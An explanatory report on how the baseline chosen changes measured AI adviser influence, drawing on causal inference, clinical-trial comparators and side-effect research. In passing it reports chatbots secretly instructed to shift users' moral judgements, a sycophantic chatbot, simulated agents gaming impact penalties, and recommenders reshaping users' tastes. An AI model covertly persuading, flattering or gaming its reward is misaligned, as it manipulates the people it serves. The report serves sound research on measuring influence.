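# Choosing the baseline against which an AI adviser's influence is measured

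## What a baseline is and why influence has no size without one

People consult AI systems about money, health, politics and ethics, and some come away with a different view. Researchers who study this influence try to work out how much of the change the system caused and whether the change was good for the person. An AI adviser is any chatbot or similar system that someone consults while making up their mind. A baseline is the alternative to which a researcher compares the outcome of using the adviser, such as no help, a web search, or a talk with a human expert. The same conversation can appear to have a large effect compared with one baseline and almost none compared with another.

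In an invented example, a large group of people rate a moral claim from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement), and their average rating is 40. After discussing the claim with an AI adviser, they rate it again and average 56. Suppose an all-seeing observer could also tell us that, over the same period, the same people would have averaged 41 with no assistance and 50 after a web search.

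| Situation | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Before anything happens | 40 |
| Afterwards, with no assistance | 41 |
| Afterwards, with a web search | 50 |
| Afterwards, with the AI adviser | 56 |

### Why the shift is not the effect

The shift is the difference between a person's view before and after using an adviser, and here it averages 16 points. It is the easiest number to collect and the most likely to appear in a headline. But one of those 16 points would have occurred without the adviser, because people think about a question after being asked it, hear things from friends, and answer a little differently the second time for no particular reason.

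An error of one point hardly matters, but the before-and-after record would look the same if the error were much larger. If these people would have risen to 52 without the adviser, the adviser would account for only 4 of the 16 points. If they would have fallen to 30, it would account for 26.

A small experiment at the University of Hong Kong closely resembles the invented case. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate the immorality of acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a nine-point scale. Each person then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral conversation. When the first rating was above the midpoint, the persuading chatbot argued for leniency. Among the 47 people who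 also returned two weeks later, ratings in those scenarios fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation. Ratings in the neutral scenarios barely moved, from 5.58 to 5.55. Subtracting the neutral change from the persuasion change leaves about 0.47 points attributable to the persuasion.

Even this comparison needs some care, because the leniency scenarios had high first ratings, and high ratings tend to move back toward the middle when people are asked again, with or without a chatbot. The neutral scenarios mixed high and low first ratings, so any such drift would largely have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this explanation. A good baseline should therefore show how much the same kind of rating, from the same starting point, changes without the persuasion.

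Designers of AI agents have encountered a similar mistake. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) studies agents that lose reward for disturbing their surroundings. If disturbance is measured against the starting state of the world, the agent loses reward even for changes it did not cause. In the paper's simulated sushi restaurant, the agent takes a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because an eaten dish counts as a departure from the starting state. An adviser scored by its developers on raw shifts would have a similar incentive to hold people at 40, including people who were about to change their minds for reasons of their own.

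### Potential outcomes, arms and contrasts

Statisticians normally use potential outcomes to state what the shift leaves out. Y(AI) is the rating a person would give after talking to the adviser, and Y(none) is the rating the same person would give after no assistance. Both are defined in advance, and which one occurs depends on whether the person talks to the adviser. The adviser's effect on that person, relative to no assistance, is Y(AI) − Y(none).

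The words "relative to no assistance" are part of the definition. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) sets out this model, credits it chiefly to the statistician Donald Rubin, and insists that "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause". If the baseline is a web search instead, the second term becomes Y(search) and the answer changes. Influence has no size without a baseline because there is no baseline-free effect of the adviser for these differences to approximate.

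We can observe only one of the two potential outcomes. A woman who talks to the adviser on Tuesday cannot also not talk to it that day. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. One way around it is to assume that nothing would have changed without the intervention. Someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on can reasonably assume that it would otherwise have stayed dark. Anyone who treats the shift in a rating as the adviser's effect likewise assumes that the rating would have stayed at 40, but this is less safe because opinions are less stable than lamps. Trying both conditions on one person in turn does not help much either, because someone who has heard the adviser's arguments cannot go back to not having heard them.

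The other way around the problem is to estimate the average influence across a population instead of the influence on each person. The average of Y(AI) − Y(none) over a population equals the average of Y(AI) minus the average of Y(none), and the two averages can come from different people. A researcher therefore randomly assigns participants to groups, called arms, that each receive one condition. The contrast is the average outcome in the AI adviser arm minus the average outcome under a named baseline. In the invented case, the contrast is 56 − 41 = 15 when the baseline is no assistance and 56 − 50 = 6 when it is web search.

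Randomness matters because people who choose to ask an AI may already differ from people who do not. They may be less sure of their view, and so more likely to change it. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), guidance that drug regulators wrote for companies testing new medicines, recommends random assignment because it removes systematic differences between groups, including differences in characteristics that nobody thought to measure. Studies of AI influence now use the same method. Google DeepMind (2026), for example, measured people's attitudes, randomly assigned them to a condition without AI or to one of two conditions with it, and then measured their attitudes again. The first measurement makes the estimate more precise and shows where people started, but the causal claim rests on the comparison between groups.

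The same average effect can conceal different effects on individuals. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Survival is 80% under both, so both have a contrast of 30 percentage points with no treatment. Yet under the second treatment, one patient in ten dies who would have lived without it. Similarly, a contrast of 15 points in opinion could mean that everyone moved up by 15, or that half the people rose by 40 and half fell by 10.

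### How the contrasts fit together

With arms for the adviser, web search and no assistance, the contrasts obey a simple identity:

AI − none = (AI − search) + (search − none)

15 = 6 + 9

The 15 measures the adviser's effect on people's views compared with having nothing. The 6 measures its effect compared with a web search, and the 9 measures the effect of a web search compared with having nothing. The first difference always equals the sum of the other two, because the average for search is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels.

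The sign of an adviser's influence can also depend on the baseline. Suppose the web search would have raised people's agreement to 60, which is 19 points higher than with no assistance. The same conversation then raised agreement by 15 points relative to no assistance and lowered it by 4 points relative to search.

The 9 and the 6 are differences in where people ended up, so they can't show how much of the adviser's influence came from information and how much came from persuasion. The search arm measures what people conclude when they use a search engine, but the adviser might have brought people to 56 without mentioning a single fact that a search would have turned up. The sum is also unreliable if its terms come from different populations, claims or years, so a researcher cannot take the 9 from another study and expect the total to be correct.

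In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), each participant worked through several decision tasks, some with no AI conversation, some with a chatbot meant to resemble ordinary consumer products, and some with a more sycophantic chatbot, meaning one more inclined to tell users what they would like to hear. The only difference between the two chatbots was a line added to the sycophantic one's standing instructions, telling it to help people feel confident in the choice they were already leaning towards. The effect of the sycophantic chatbot relative to no conversation is therefore the effect of an ordinary conversation plus the effect of the extra sycophancy.

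A study that lacks an arm cannot make the comparisons that require it. In the first study of *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), participants judged 20 moral dilemmas alone and later discussed them with one of two chatbots that the researchers had given different moral leanings. No group went without a chatbot at the second stage. The difference between the two groups is therefore a sound estimate of one chatbot's effect relative to the other, but not of either chatbot's effect relative to no assistance. If both chatbots had shifted people's judgments by the same amount in the same direction, the difference would have been zero.

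### What would have happened, and what should have

A baseline can do two quite different jobs. A causal baseline is an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. A normative baseline is an estimate of where the person ought to have ended up. There are five main candidates:

- No assistance, where the person is left to their own thoughts and ordinary life.
- Web search, where the person looks the question up without an AI adviser.
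- A human expert, where the person talks the question over with someone who knows the subject.
- A differently tuned model, which is another AI system that differs from the adviser in its training or its instructions.
- A reflective estimate, which is an estimate, with its uncertainty, of what the person would conclude after careful and well-informed reflection.

No assistance, search, the expert and the differently tuned model are causal baselines, and a researcher can run each as an arm of an experiment. Many experiments replace plain inactivity with an active control, an arm in which participants do something comparable to the treatment. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), for example, they chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. (In drug trials, "active control" means a rival treatment with real effects of its own, which is closer to the role of search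 or an expert here.) The reflective estimate is normative, meaning that it serves as a standard. It is worded like a causal baseline, since it concerns what someone "would" conclude, but hardly anyone who consults a chatbot would otherwise have spent weeks in careful study.

Philosophers studying threats encountered this division long ago. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off and an offer is a proposal to make them better off, so both depend on a baseline. Kiener's *Coercion* retells Robert Nozick's 1969 example of a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what normally happens, but it is plainly a threat if the baseline is what morality requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the two baselines usually coincide and that they differ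 especially under entrenched injustice, where the usual course of events is itself wrong.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) gives a milder example from the literature on harm, in which a diner leaves no tip. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, it sounds natural to say that the diner has harmed the waiter. Where tipping is rare, the diner has merely failed to do the waiter a favour. According to the paper, reasonable people can disagree about the right default, and therefore about whether the diner did any harm. Richens and colleagues likewise let the default vary with the purpose, using a placebo to judge a medicine and standard clinical practice to judge a negligent doctor.

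Most disputes about AI influence come from using one sort of baseline as if it were the other. A critic who says that the adviser in the invented case pushed people 15 points off course has measured the change correctly from 41, but has also assumed, without saying so, that 41 was where they belonged. People also make the reverse mistake of treating the standard as the starting point. If careful reflection would have brought these people to 60, someone might report that the adviser "lowered" agreement by 4 points, when it raised agreement by 15 points to 56, still short of the standard.

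A causal baseline can become a standard without anyone deciding that it should. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) wanted to flag software that changes users' tastes in unwelcome ways while choosing what their feeds contain. They rejected users' initial tastes as too crude a baseline, because people change anyway. Instead, they proposed the "natural" changes that would occur without the recommender, which they approximated with a feed of random items. Their method cautiously treats departures from that path as suspect, though they admit that some may be harmless. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) later pointed out the value judgements in this choice. Users might grow more polarised without the recommender, and it is hard to see why that should count as the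 safe outcome. "Without the recommender" could also mean a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's product or no platform at all.

Krakovna and colleagues simulated an agent that took such a baseline as its target. The agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken had the agent done nothing.

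### Steering and help

Steering is influence that moves people away from where they should end up by a stated standard, or that works by bypassing their reasoning. Help is influence that moves people toward that standard by engaging their reasoning. Both definitions are provisional, and both depend on where people end up and how they are influenced. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots in practice, uses the same two considerations to describe the distortion of a user's value judgements: changes that do not reflect the user's "authentic values", and directive guidance that bypasses the user's own judgement.

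Neither word applies until someone has stated the standard. If reflection would take the people in the invented case to 60, the adviser brought them most of the way there, and its 15 points may count as help. If reflection would take them to 42, the same 15 points moved them well past it. The causal contrast is the same in both versions. An adviser that used flattery to bring people to exactly the right rating would still be steering them, and comparing average ratings could not reveal this.

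A study can use both sorts of baseline and keep them separate. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans chat with AI models, a randomly chosen quarter about travel and the rest about policy proposals. The travel group is the causal baseline. The normative baseline comes from earlier deliberative polls, in which randomly selected citizens gave their views before and after reading balanced material, questioning experts and discussing the proposals. Views tended to move in the same direction after the policy chats as they had in the polls, and the travel group showed no such pattern. Hewitt and colleagues interpret this as evidence of broadly desirable influence, but warn that a model may lead people to the same views as deliberation does through a very different process.

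## Matching the baseline to the decision

The first step in designing a comparison is to write down the decision that the number will inform. In *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026) liken much medical research to the novel in which aliens seek the answer to life, the universe and everything and get 42, which is useless because their question was too vague. "The adviser shifts opinion by 6 points" has the same problem until someone says what they would do differently if the figure were 2 or 12.

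Once the decision is on paper, the baseline usually follows from it: it is the situation that would result from deciding the other way.

### Five decisions and their baselines

A public library might consider putting an AI adviser on its computers, where visitors could discuss questions such as how to vote on a local ballot measure.

Suppose first that the library has no other help to offer and must decide whether to provide the adviser at all. If it decides not to, visitors will carry on as usual, and some will look things up at home. The baseline is therefore no assistance, with visitors still free to look things up themselves. A researcher who forbids this compares the adviser with a situation that the library's refusal would not produce.

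If the adviser would replace a search engine already on the library's computers, rejecting the adviser leaves visitors with web search. In the invented case from earlier, the difference between the adviser and no assistance was 15 points, but search alone accounted for 9 of them, so only the remaining 6 depend on this decision.

A library that hopes to replace its staffed advice desk with an AI adviser needs to use the human advisers as its baseline. The case for replacement depends on the AI and the human advisers having about the same influence, so the study needs an equivalence margin, a range of differences that the researcher fixes in advance as too small to matter. If the margin is 3 points either way, an estimated difference of 1 point doesn't establish equivalence when the data are also compatible with a difference of 8.

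The company that makes the adviser may find that users shift their views more after a change in how it trains the model, and have to decide whether to reverse that change. The baseline for this decision is a differently tuned model, ideally the same model without that one change. Comparing the adviser with a search engine would mix the effect of the training change with the effects of all the other differences between a chatbot and a search engine.

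Finally, the library or the company may want to know whether people ended up with views they would hold on reflection. Answering that requires a reflective estimate, which no causal baseline can replace.

To see how much the answers can differ, suppose the all-seeing observer adds three figures to the invented case. The same people would have averaged 55 after talking to a human expert and 48 after talking to the adviser as it was before the training change. The best estimate of their reflective view is 60, give or take 6.

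| Decision | Baseline | Average under the baseline | Adviser (56) minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer the adviser at all? | No assistance | 41 | 15 |
| Prefer it to existing tools? | Web search | 50 | 6 |
| Let it replace human advisers? | Human expert | 55 | 1 |
| Did the training change cause the shift? | Same model without the change | 48 | 8 |
| Would people hold these views on reflection? | Reflective estimate | 60 ± 6 | −4 ± 6 |

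The company could report that its adviser moves people 1 point more than an expert does, and a critic could report that it moves them by 15 points. Both reports would be true, but neither would help the engineers, who need the 8-point figure.

### The NIH panel's model

Researchers who test counselling, exercise programmes and other health-related behavioural treatments have long quarrelled over control groups. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) convened an expert panel to sort the matter out, and Freedland, King and colleagues (2019), in *The Selection of Comparators for Randomized Controlled Trials of Health-Related Behavioral Interventions*, published its advice. They use "comparator" for what is here called a baseline. Their Pragmatic Model holds that the best comparator is the one that best serves the primary purpose of the trial, and it puts the choice in a fixed order:

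1. Place the trial within a line of research, for example as an early test of a new treatment or a late test of an established one.
2. State its primary purpose.
3. Choose the comparator that best serves that purpose.
4. Look for barriers, such as cost or ethical objections. If a small modification gets round the barrier, make it. If nothing does, reconsider whether the trial is feasible and what it is for.
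5. Look for limitations, meaning questions that the comparator leaves open or biases that it lets in. Reduce them where possible, acknowledge the rest, and leave them to later studies.
6. Settle the choice and record the reasons.

The order matters because changing the comparator changes the question the trial answers. A researcher who cannot afford the right control group may substitute a cheaper one and get a sound answer to the wrong question. Reviewers can cause the same problem by demanding a different control group. The panel thinks that many disputes over control groups are really about the trial's purpose, and that people should debate that purpose openly.

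The panel sorts comparators by the question they suit. Comparing a treatment with no treatment or a waiting list shows whether it works at all. Comparing it with usual care or a rival treatment shows how well it works relative to a realistic alternative. To find out how or why it works, researchers need a comparator that closely resembles the treatment but lacks one ingredient. For example, at least 15 trials have tested a trauma therapy with and without its characteristic eye movements to find out whether the eye movements contribute anything.

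Four of the five decisions facing the library and the company fit this scheme. Whether to offer the adviser depends on whether it has any effect, search and human experts are realistic alternatives to it, and the retrained model differs from its predecessor by one ingredient. The reflective estimate has no counterpart in health trials, which can usually do without one because patients and doctors largely agree that less depression is better. There is no such agreement about whether people should view a ballot measure more favorably.

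Comparators with the same label can also differ. Family doctors have a guideline for helping patients to stop smoking but follow it inconsistently. A trial can compare a new programme with what doctors actually do or with full adherence to the guideline. The first is closer to real life, while the second is more uniform and probably harder to beat. A library that wants to close its desk faces the same choice between its own staff as they usually perform and the best-informed specialist it could hire. Its staff are the right baseline if their help is what visitors will lose.

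Freedland and colleagues also defend differences that critics tend to call flaws. If one therapy takes six sessions and another takes ten, the amount of contact is part of each therapy. Extending the shorter one to ten would test a treatment that nobody provides. By the same reasoning, if people talk to an adviser for fifteen minutes but search for only four, a study for the library should not change either time. A researcher studying why the adviser has more effect might well equalise them.

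The panel is wary of trials with three arms because they cost more, can produce patterns that are hard to interpret, and often come from trying to answer two kinds of question at once. That seems too strict for AI advisers, since an extra arm of short online conversations costs far less than an extra arm of therapy, and several arms allow subtractions like the one that split the 15 points into 6 and 9. But the warning still applies when money is limited, because each additional arm leaves fewer people in the arm that the decision depends on.

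The model is the agreed opinion of experts, and the panel offers no evidence that trials designed this way turn out better. People designing a trial must still decide its purpose themselves. The model is useful because it keeps them from choosing that purpose out of convenience.

### Working through the steps for an AI adviser

If a library already provides a search engine and is deciding whether to replace it with an AI adviser, the best baseline is web search as visitors do it now.

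The most obvious barrier is that search engines increasingly have AI built in. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of whether AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons, notes this and suggests that researchers may want to keep the control group away from certain search engines or websites. That makes sense when measuring what AI adds to a world without it, but it would be a mistake for the library. If the library's visitors see AI-written summaries above their search results today, and would still see them if the library turned the adviser down, the summaries belong in the baseline.

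People in the search arm may also ask a chatbot the same question at home. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists such unsanctioned use among the main threats to these experiments, along with model updates during the study. The library can deal with updates by keeping the adviser on one version throughout. It cannot control what people use at home, but it can ask participants what they used and decide beforehand how to treat their answers.

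The search baseline has limitations too, since it won't show how the adviser changes minds or whether visitors are better off. Under the panel's model, the library should state these limitations and keep the search arm, because replacing it with something like a deliberately bland chatbot would leave the library's own question unanswered.

### Writing down exactly what the study estimates

Statisticians call the quantity that a study sets out to estimate its *estimand*. Medical researchers often describe it with the acronym PICO, for population, intervention, comparator and outcome. Freedland and colleagues recommend PICOT, which adds timing, partly because it discourages the belief that a treatment has an effect independent of any comparator. For the library, a full statement might read:

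*Among adults who come to the library to read about the ballot measure, what is the average difference in agreement with the measure, on a scale from 0 to 100 and two weeks later, between offering everyone the adviser and offering everyone the current search engine?*

Each part needs more detail than the sentence can hold:

- Population: who is eligible, and whether that includes people who already use chatbots every day.
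- Adviser: the model and version, its standing instructions, and how long people may talk to it.
- Baseline: which search engine, with or without AI summaries, and for how long.
- Outcome: the exact wording of the claim and the scale on which people rate it.
- Time of measurement: straight after the conversation, or late enough for a passing effect to fade.

The outcome and the baseline can interact to make a result easy to misread. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) counts how many people crossed the midpoint of a 0–100 belief scale in the direction the researchers had chosen. It reports the result as an odds ratio relative to people who read static flip cards instead of talking to an AI. Suppose a fifth of the card readers and a third of the chatbot users crossed over. The odds are then 1 to 4 and 1 to 2, so the odds ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 would mean only that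 the same share of people crossed over in both groups. That share might be large, since the cards also pushed readers in a particular direction.

Hernán and colleagues argue that PICO isn't detailed enough, even with additions, because it leaves out how to handle people who don't follow the plan. They recommend writing the protocol of the trial one would ideally run, which includes choosing which of two effects to estimate. The effect of assignment compares what happens when everyone is offered one option with what happens when everyone is offered the other, whatever they go on to do. The per-protocol effect compares what would happen under each option if everyone followed the plan.

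Suppose the adviser would raise agreement by 6 points relative to search in anyone who talked to it, but 40% of visitors ignore the offer and search as usual. The per-protocol effect is 6 points, and the effect of assignment is 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 points. The library should use the effect of assignment, because visitors will ignore the adviser in real life too. The per-protocol effect is the right measure for a company that wants to know how its model affects the people who use it.

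Obtaining the 6 by dropping everyone who ignored the adviser and comparing the rest with the search arm loses the benefit of random assignment, because the people who remain chose to talk to the adviser. The per-protocol effect is the effect there would be if *everyone* followed the plan, and estimating it requires assumptions about why some people did not.

The plan must also define what counts as following it. In a drug trial, a patient who stops because of serious side effects may still be following the protocol, but one who stops because he dislikes his doctor is not. Likewise, a user who ends the chat when satisfied may be using the adviser as intended, but one who switches to a rival chatbot is not.

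### When the baseline becomes a training target

So far, this report has used the baseline to measure the influence of an adviser that already exists. A developer can also build the baseline into training, by rewarding the system for doing its task and penalising it for moving the world, or the user, away from the baseline. The choice of baseline then also affects how the system behaves, because the system will exploit any kind of influence that the penalty doesn't cover.

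Research on side effects in the late 2010s worked out several of these consequences in miniature. Krakovna and colleagues gave their simulated agents the following reward at each step:

total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far the current state of the world is from the baseline state, and β sets how heavily that distance counts. The researchers compared three baselines and scored the agents from 0 for the undesirable behaviour to 1 for the best possible behaviour.

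The *starting-state* baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. It led the agent in the sushi restaurant to take a customer's dish off the belt. With two of the three distance measures, agents trained on this baseline scored 0 in the restaurant, worse than the 0.8 scored by an agent with no safety penalty.

The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything. The sushi problem disappears, since the customer eats the dish in that world too. But the agent that rescued a vase kept receiving a penalty until it put the vase back on the belt, where it would break. Several versions of this penalty scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. An adviser trained this way might give someone a good argument to earn its reward, then talk them out of it before the conversation ended.

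The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had acted as it did up to the last step and then done nothing. Each action counts once, when the agent takes it, so the agent gains nothing by undoing it later. This baseline did well in both the restaurant and the vase problem. On its own, however, it misses delayed effects. When an agent sets a vase on the belt, the vase has not broken yet, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare how the future would unfold from the current state and from the baseline state if the agent took no further action.

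Even so, doing nothing is not always harmless. They give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. At any moment, doing nothing would cause a crash, which would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent is not penalized for spilling it. Similarly, an adviser's early message might wrongly move people from 40 to 50. If the adviser then stayed silent, they would remain at 50, so the stepwise baseline is now 50. A penalty on any departure from that baseline would discourage the adviser from correcting its mistake.

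| Baseline | What the agent is compared with | Bad incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Prevent changes that others would make |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Undo good results after collecting the reward |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its last action | Ignore harm that doing nothing would also cause |

Later researchers have adjusted the idea. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses stepwise inaction but penalises only negative effects. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise penalises harm relative to a reference action, which the designer can specify in advance or take from a baseline policy.

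### Safe shifts in recommender systems

Carroll and colleagues applied the same approach to people's tastes in their 2022 work on recommender systems. They use "safe shifts" to mean the changes in taste that a designer is willing to trust, and they penalise a recommender for taking users far from these shifts.

Their distance measure takes each item a user picks from the recommender's feed and scores how well it matches the user's current preferences, then how well it matches the preferences the user would have had on the safe path. The distance is the sum of the differences between the two scores. A video that scores 8 on the user's current preferences and 1 on the safe-path preferences adds 7. A large total means that users now enjoy items they would not have cared for on the safe path.

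They tried two versions of the safe path. One was users' initial preferences, which is the starting-state baseline again. The other was the "natural" change in preferences, which they approximated with a feed of random items. Ideally, "natural" would mean how preferences would change in someone who could see and take in all the available content, but nobody can do that.

They then trained one recommender, in simulation, to maximise long-run engagement, and a second to maximise the sum of three equally weighted scores: engagement under users' actual preferences, under their initial preferences, and under the preferences they would have had if they had been shown random items.

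| Preferences used to score the chosen items | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those users came to have (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had with random items | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the recommender drew users toward one small region of possible tastes, and by the end they were choosing things that would have had no value to them at the start. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by about 30%, which is a lot for a company to give up. The pattern held when the researchers trained the recommender on a learned model of the users instead of on the simulated users.

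These numbers show that the method can work, but they are weak evidence of how well it would work in practice. The second recommender was trained on the scores used to judge it, so it was bound to look better on them. The users were simulated, and the researchers designed the simulation so that a recommender could gain by changing users' tastes. They acknowledge that real preferences may behave differently.

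### What followed

Two years later, an overlapping group of researchers, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), concluded in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that neither version of the safe path would work as a general target. They start from the premise that any claim of influence needs a baseline. They define influence as any difference between how a person's preferences develop with the system and how they would have developed had it done nothing. They then compare eight goals that a designer might give a system whose users' preferences can change, and each one either encourages unwelcome influence in some cases or is too cautious to be practical.

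One of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows that anchoring a system to people's initial preferences does not even stop the system from changing those preferences. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he is doing nothing about it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry. Once he is a poet, he hates it, but the assistant will keep him at it because it still serves the preferences he started with. Anchoring to his natural development can fail in the same way, and it also rules out helping people to improve on what they would have become by themselves.

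The most cautious of the eight goals permits a system to act only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing, under every set of preferences they could come to have. Doing nothing always passes this test, and in some of the paper's examples it is the only option that passes. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that the rule would often lead to inaction in real situations too. They propose instead a budget, in which the designer measures, at each step, the distance between the preferences expected under the system and those expected under a baseline policy, then caps both the distance at any one step and the total over time.

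They leave the choice of baseline open but suggest that it should vary with the setting, with minimal intervention as the baseline in some contexts and a human tutor in education. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people are already on a harmful course, as with addiction. A budget therefore depends on the baseline, as any other measure of influence does. If a regulator capped the influence of the adviser in the invented case at 10 points, the adviser would exceed the cap when compared with no assistance (15 points) but stay within it when compared with web search (6 points).

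*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes a baseline used to measure impact and constrain behaviour from one used to judge whether a system performs well. In the side-effects literature, baselines serve only the first purpose. A developer should be clear about this distinction before choosing any such cap, because an adviser that stays close to what people would have thought without it satisfies the constraint but may still be no use to them.

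## No assistance

The 15-point contrast in the invented case depended on an all-seeing observer who knew how people would have rated the claim with no assistance. A researcher has to create that situation with real people and decide what they do while others talk to the adviser. At least four arrangements are called "no assistance", and they can produce different estimates of the adviser's influence.

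### Four kinds of no assistance

As before, people start at an average rating of 40 and reach 56 after talking to the adviser. The observer now gives a figure for each arrangement.

| Comparison | Average rating | Adviser (56) minus comparison | What it removes | What it leaves in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same people's earlier view | 40 | 16 | Lasting differences between people | Everything that happened between the two ratings |
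| A group that only answers the question twice | 41 | 15 | Drift, regression to the mean | Time spent thinking about the question, the experience of chatting, what the adviser said |
| A group that thinks or writes about the question alone for the same time | 44 | 12 | Drift, regression to the mean, time spent thinking | The experience of chatting, what the adviser said |
| A group that chats with an AI about something unrelated | 42 | 14 | Drift, regression to the mean, the experience of chatting | Time spent thinking about the question, what the adviser said |

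Drift is change that would have happened anyway, because of news, friends or mood. Regression to the mean matters most when researchers recruit people for their extreme answers. Any answer combines a fairly settled opinion with some passing noise, and people who give very high answers are more likely than others to have had noise pushing them up. When they answer again the noise is different, and their average falls. If m is the average in the whole population, x is the selected group's first average, and r is the correlation between first and second answers, then under simple assumptions:

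expected second average = m + r × (x − m)

If the population averages 50 and first and second ratings correlate at 0.9, a group selected for high first ratings, averaging 80, will average 77 the second time without any persuasion.

The Slate Star Codex post *Powerless Placebos* (2018), about medical trials, points out that people go to the doctor when they are sickest, so most of them soon get better whatever the doctor does. The post suggests that these recoveries probably explain much of the placebo effect's reputation. Similarly, if people view a tax more favourably after an unrelated chat about travel, a researcher could wrongly credit the chat with the change. To find out whether the chat was the reason, the researcher would need another group that answers the questions twice with no chat in between.

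Writing alone about the question for ten minutes controls for the time an adviser's user spends thinking about it, while chatting with a chatbot about an unrelated topic, such as cats, controls for having a conversation. To control for both, a researcher would need a chat about the question in which the AI contributes no arguments, and that comes close to using a differently tuned model as the baseline.

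An unrelated chat has a practical advantage over the other arrangements. Some people abandon a study when they find they have to hold a conversation. If only the adviser arm has one, only that arm loses them, and the two arms no longer contain the same kinds of people. But an unrelated chat can't stop participants from guessing what the researchers hope to find, which is much easier after hearing an AI argue for a claim than after discussing travel.

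### The earlier view as a standard

In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues consider using a person's earlier view to judge harm. They start from a definition under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Applying the definition requires an assumption about how she would have been without the action, and the simplest is that she would have stayed as she was. That assumption implies that any significant change is harmful.

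They object that people change without anyone manipulating them, and that many changes are good. A news recommender that keeps its readers informed constantly changes their beliefs. This measure would rate it as more harmful the more its readers learned.

A control group that answers twice without assistance addresses the first objection, because it shows how much people would have changed their answers anyway. The second objection requires a normative baseline, which no control group can supply.

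Other researchers have proposed to avoid the question of harm by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues reply that this would condemn software that chooses the order of maths exercises to help students learn, because its purpose is to change what students believe. People can also consent to influence, for example by asking a recommender to get them to study more mathematics. Someone who asks an adviser to talk them out of an impulsive purchase has consented in much the same way.

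Using "what would have happened without the system" as the baseline, instead of the person's earlier view, brings in value judgements of its own, as it did for recommender systems. "Without the system" can also mean several things. A researcher who takes away participants' phones treats unaided judgement as the normal condition, while one who lets them keep their phones includes in the baseline whatever search engines, relatives and rival chatbots would have told them.

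Choosing the baseline also requires judging which parts of a person the system should leave alone. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can separate these parts cleanly from the rest. Researchers who record whether people agree with a claim, but not how confident they are or whom they trust, have made this judgement without discussing it.

### Choosing a placebo

In many political science survey experiments, the control group reads a placebo, a text unrelated to the topic. The placebo is meant to cancel what Porter and Velez (2021) call nonspecific effects, which come from incidental features of the experiment rather than the message under study. In *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, they reviewed published experiments and found that researchers use placebos inconsistently, with little evidence to guide them.

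The difficulty is that a placebo may have an effect of its own, and the contrast subtracts it:

contrast = effect of the adviser − effect of the placebo

Suppose the claim in the invented case is that the government should spend more on public services, and people who read nothing would average 41. A placebo text about a heroic ambulance crew might raise the control group's average to 44 and shrink the contrast from 15 to 12, while one about a corrupt mayor might lower the average to 38 and increase the contrast to 18. Neither text mentions public spending, and a researcher could choose either in good faith.

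Porter and Velez recommend averaging over many placebos when researchers don't know exactly which nonspecific effects they need to cancel. They generated 5,000 different placebo texts with GPT-2, an early language model, and used them in two experiments with 2,975 people. Automating the process also gives researchers less opportunity to pick a placebo that makes the result look better.

Averaging over several placebos reduces the error that comes from the choice of placebo. If placebos differ in their effects with a standard deviation of 3 points, a study with one randomly chosen placebo has a typical error of 3 points from that choice. With K placebos, the typical error is 3 divided by the square root of K, so nine placebos reduce it to 1 point and 5,000 make it negligible.

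Averaging over many placebos does not remove a bias they all share. Crabtree and Marx, in *Improving Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, used GPT-2 to generate more than a million placebos from 4,335 seed phrases, the opening words that the model continues. The texts' tone, from positive to negative, varied enormously with the race, gender, religion or politics mentioned in the phrase, and the model magnified biases in its training text. If the seed phrases lean one way, adding more placebos only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Newer models write far better than GPT-2, but this problem could arise with any generator.

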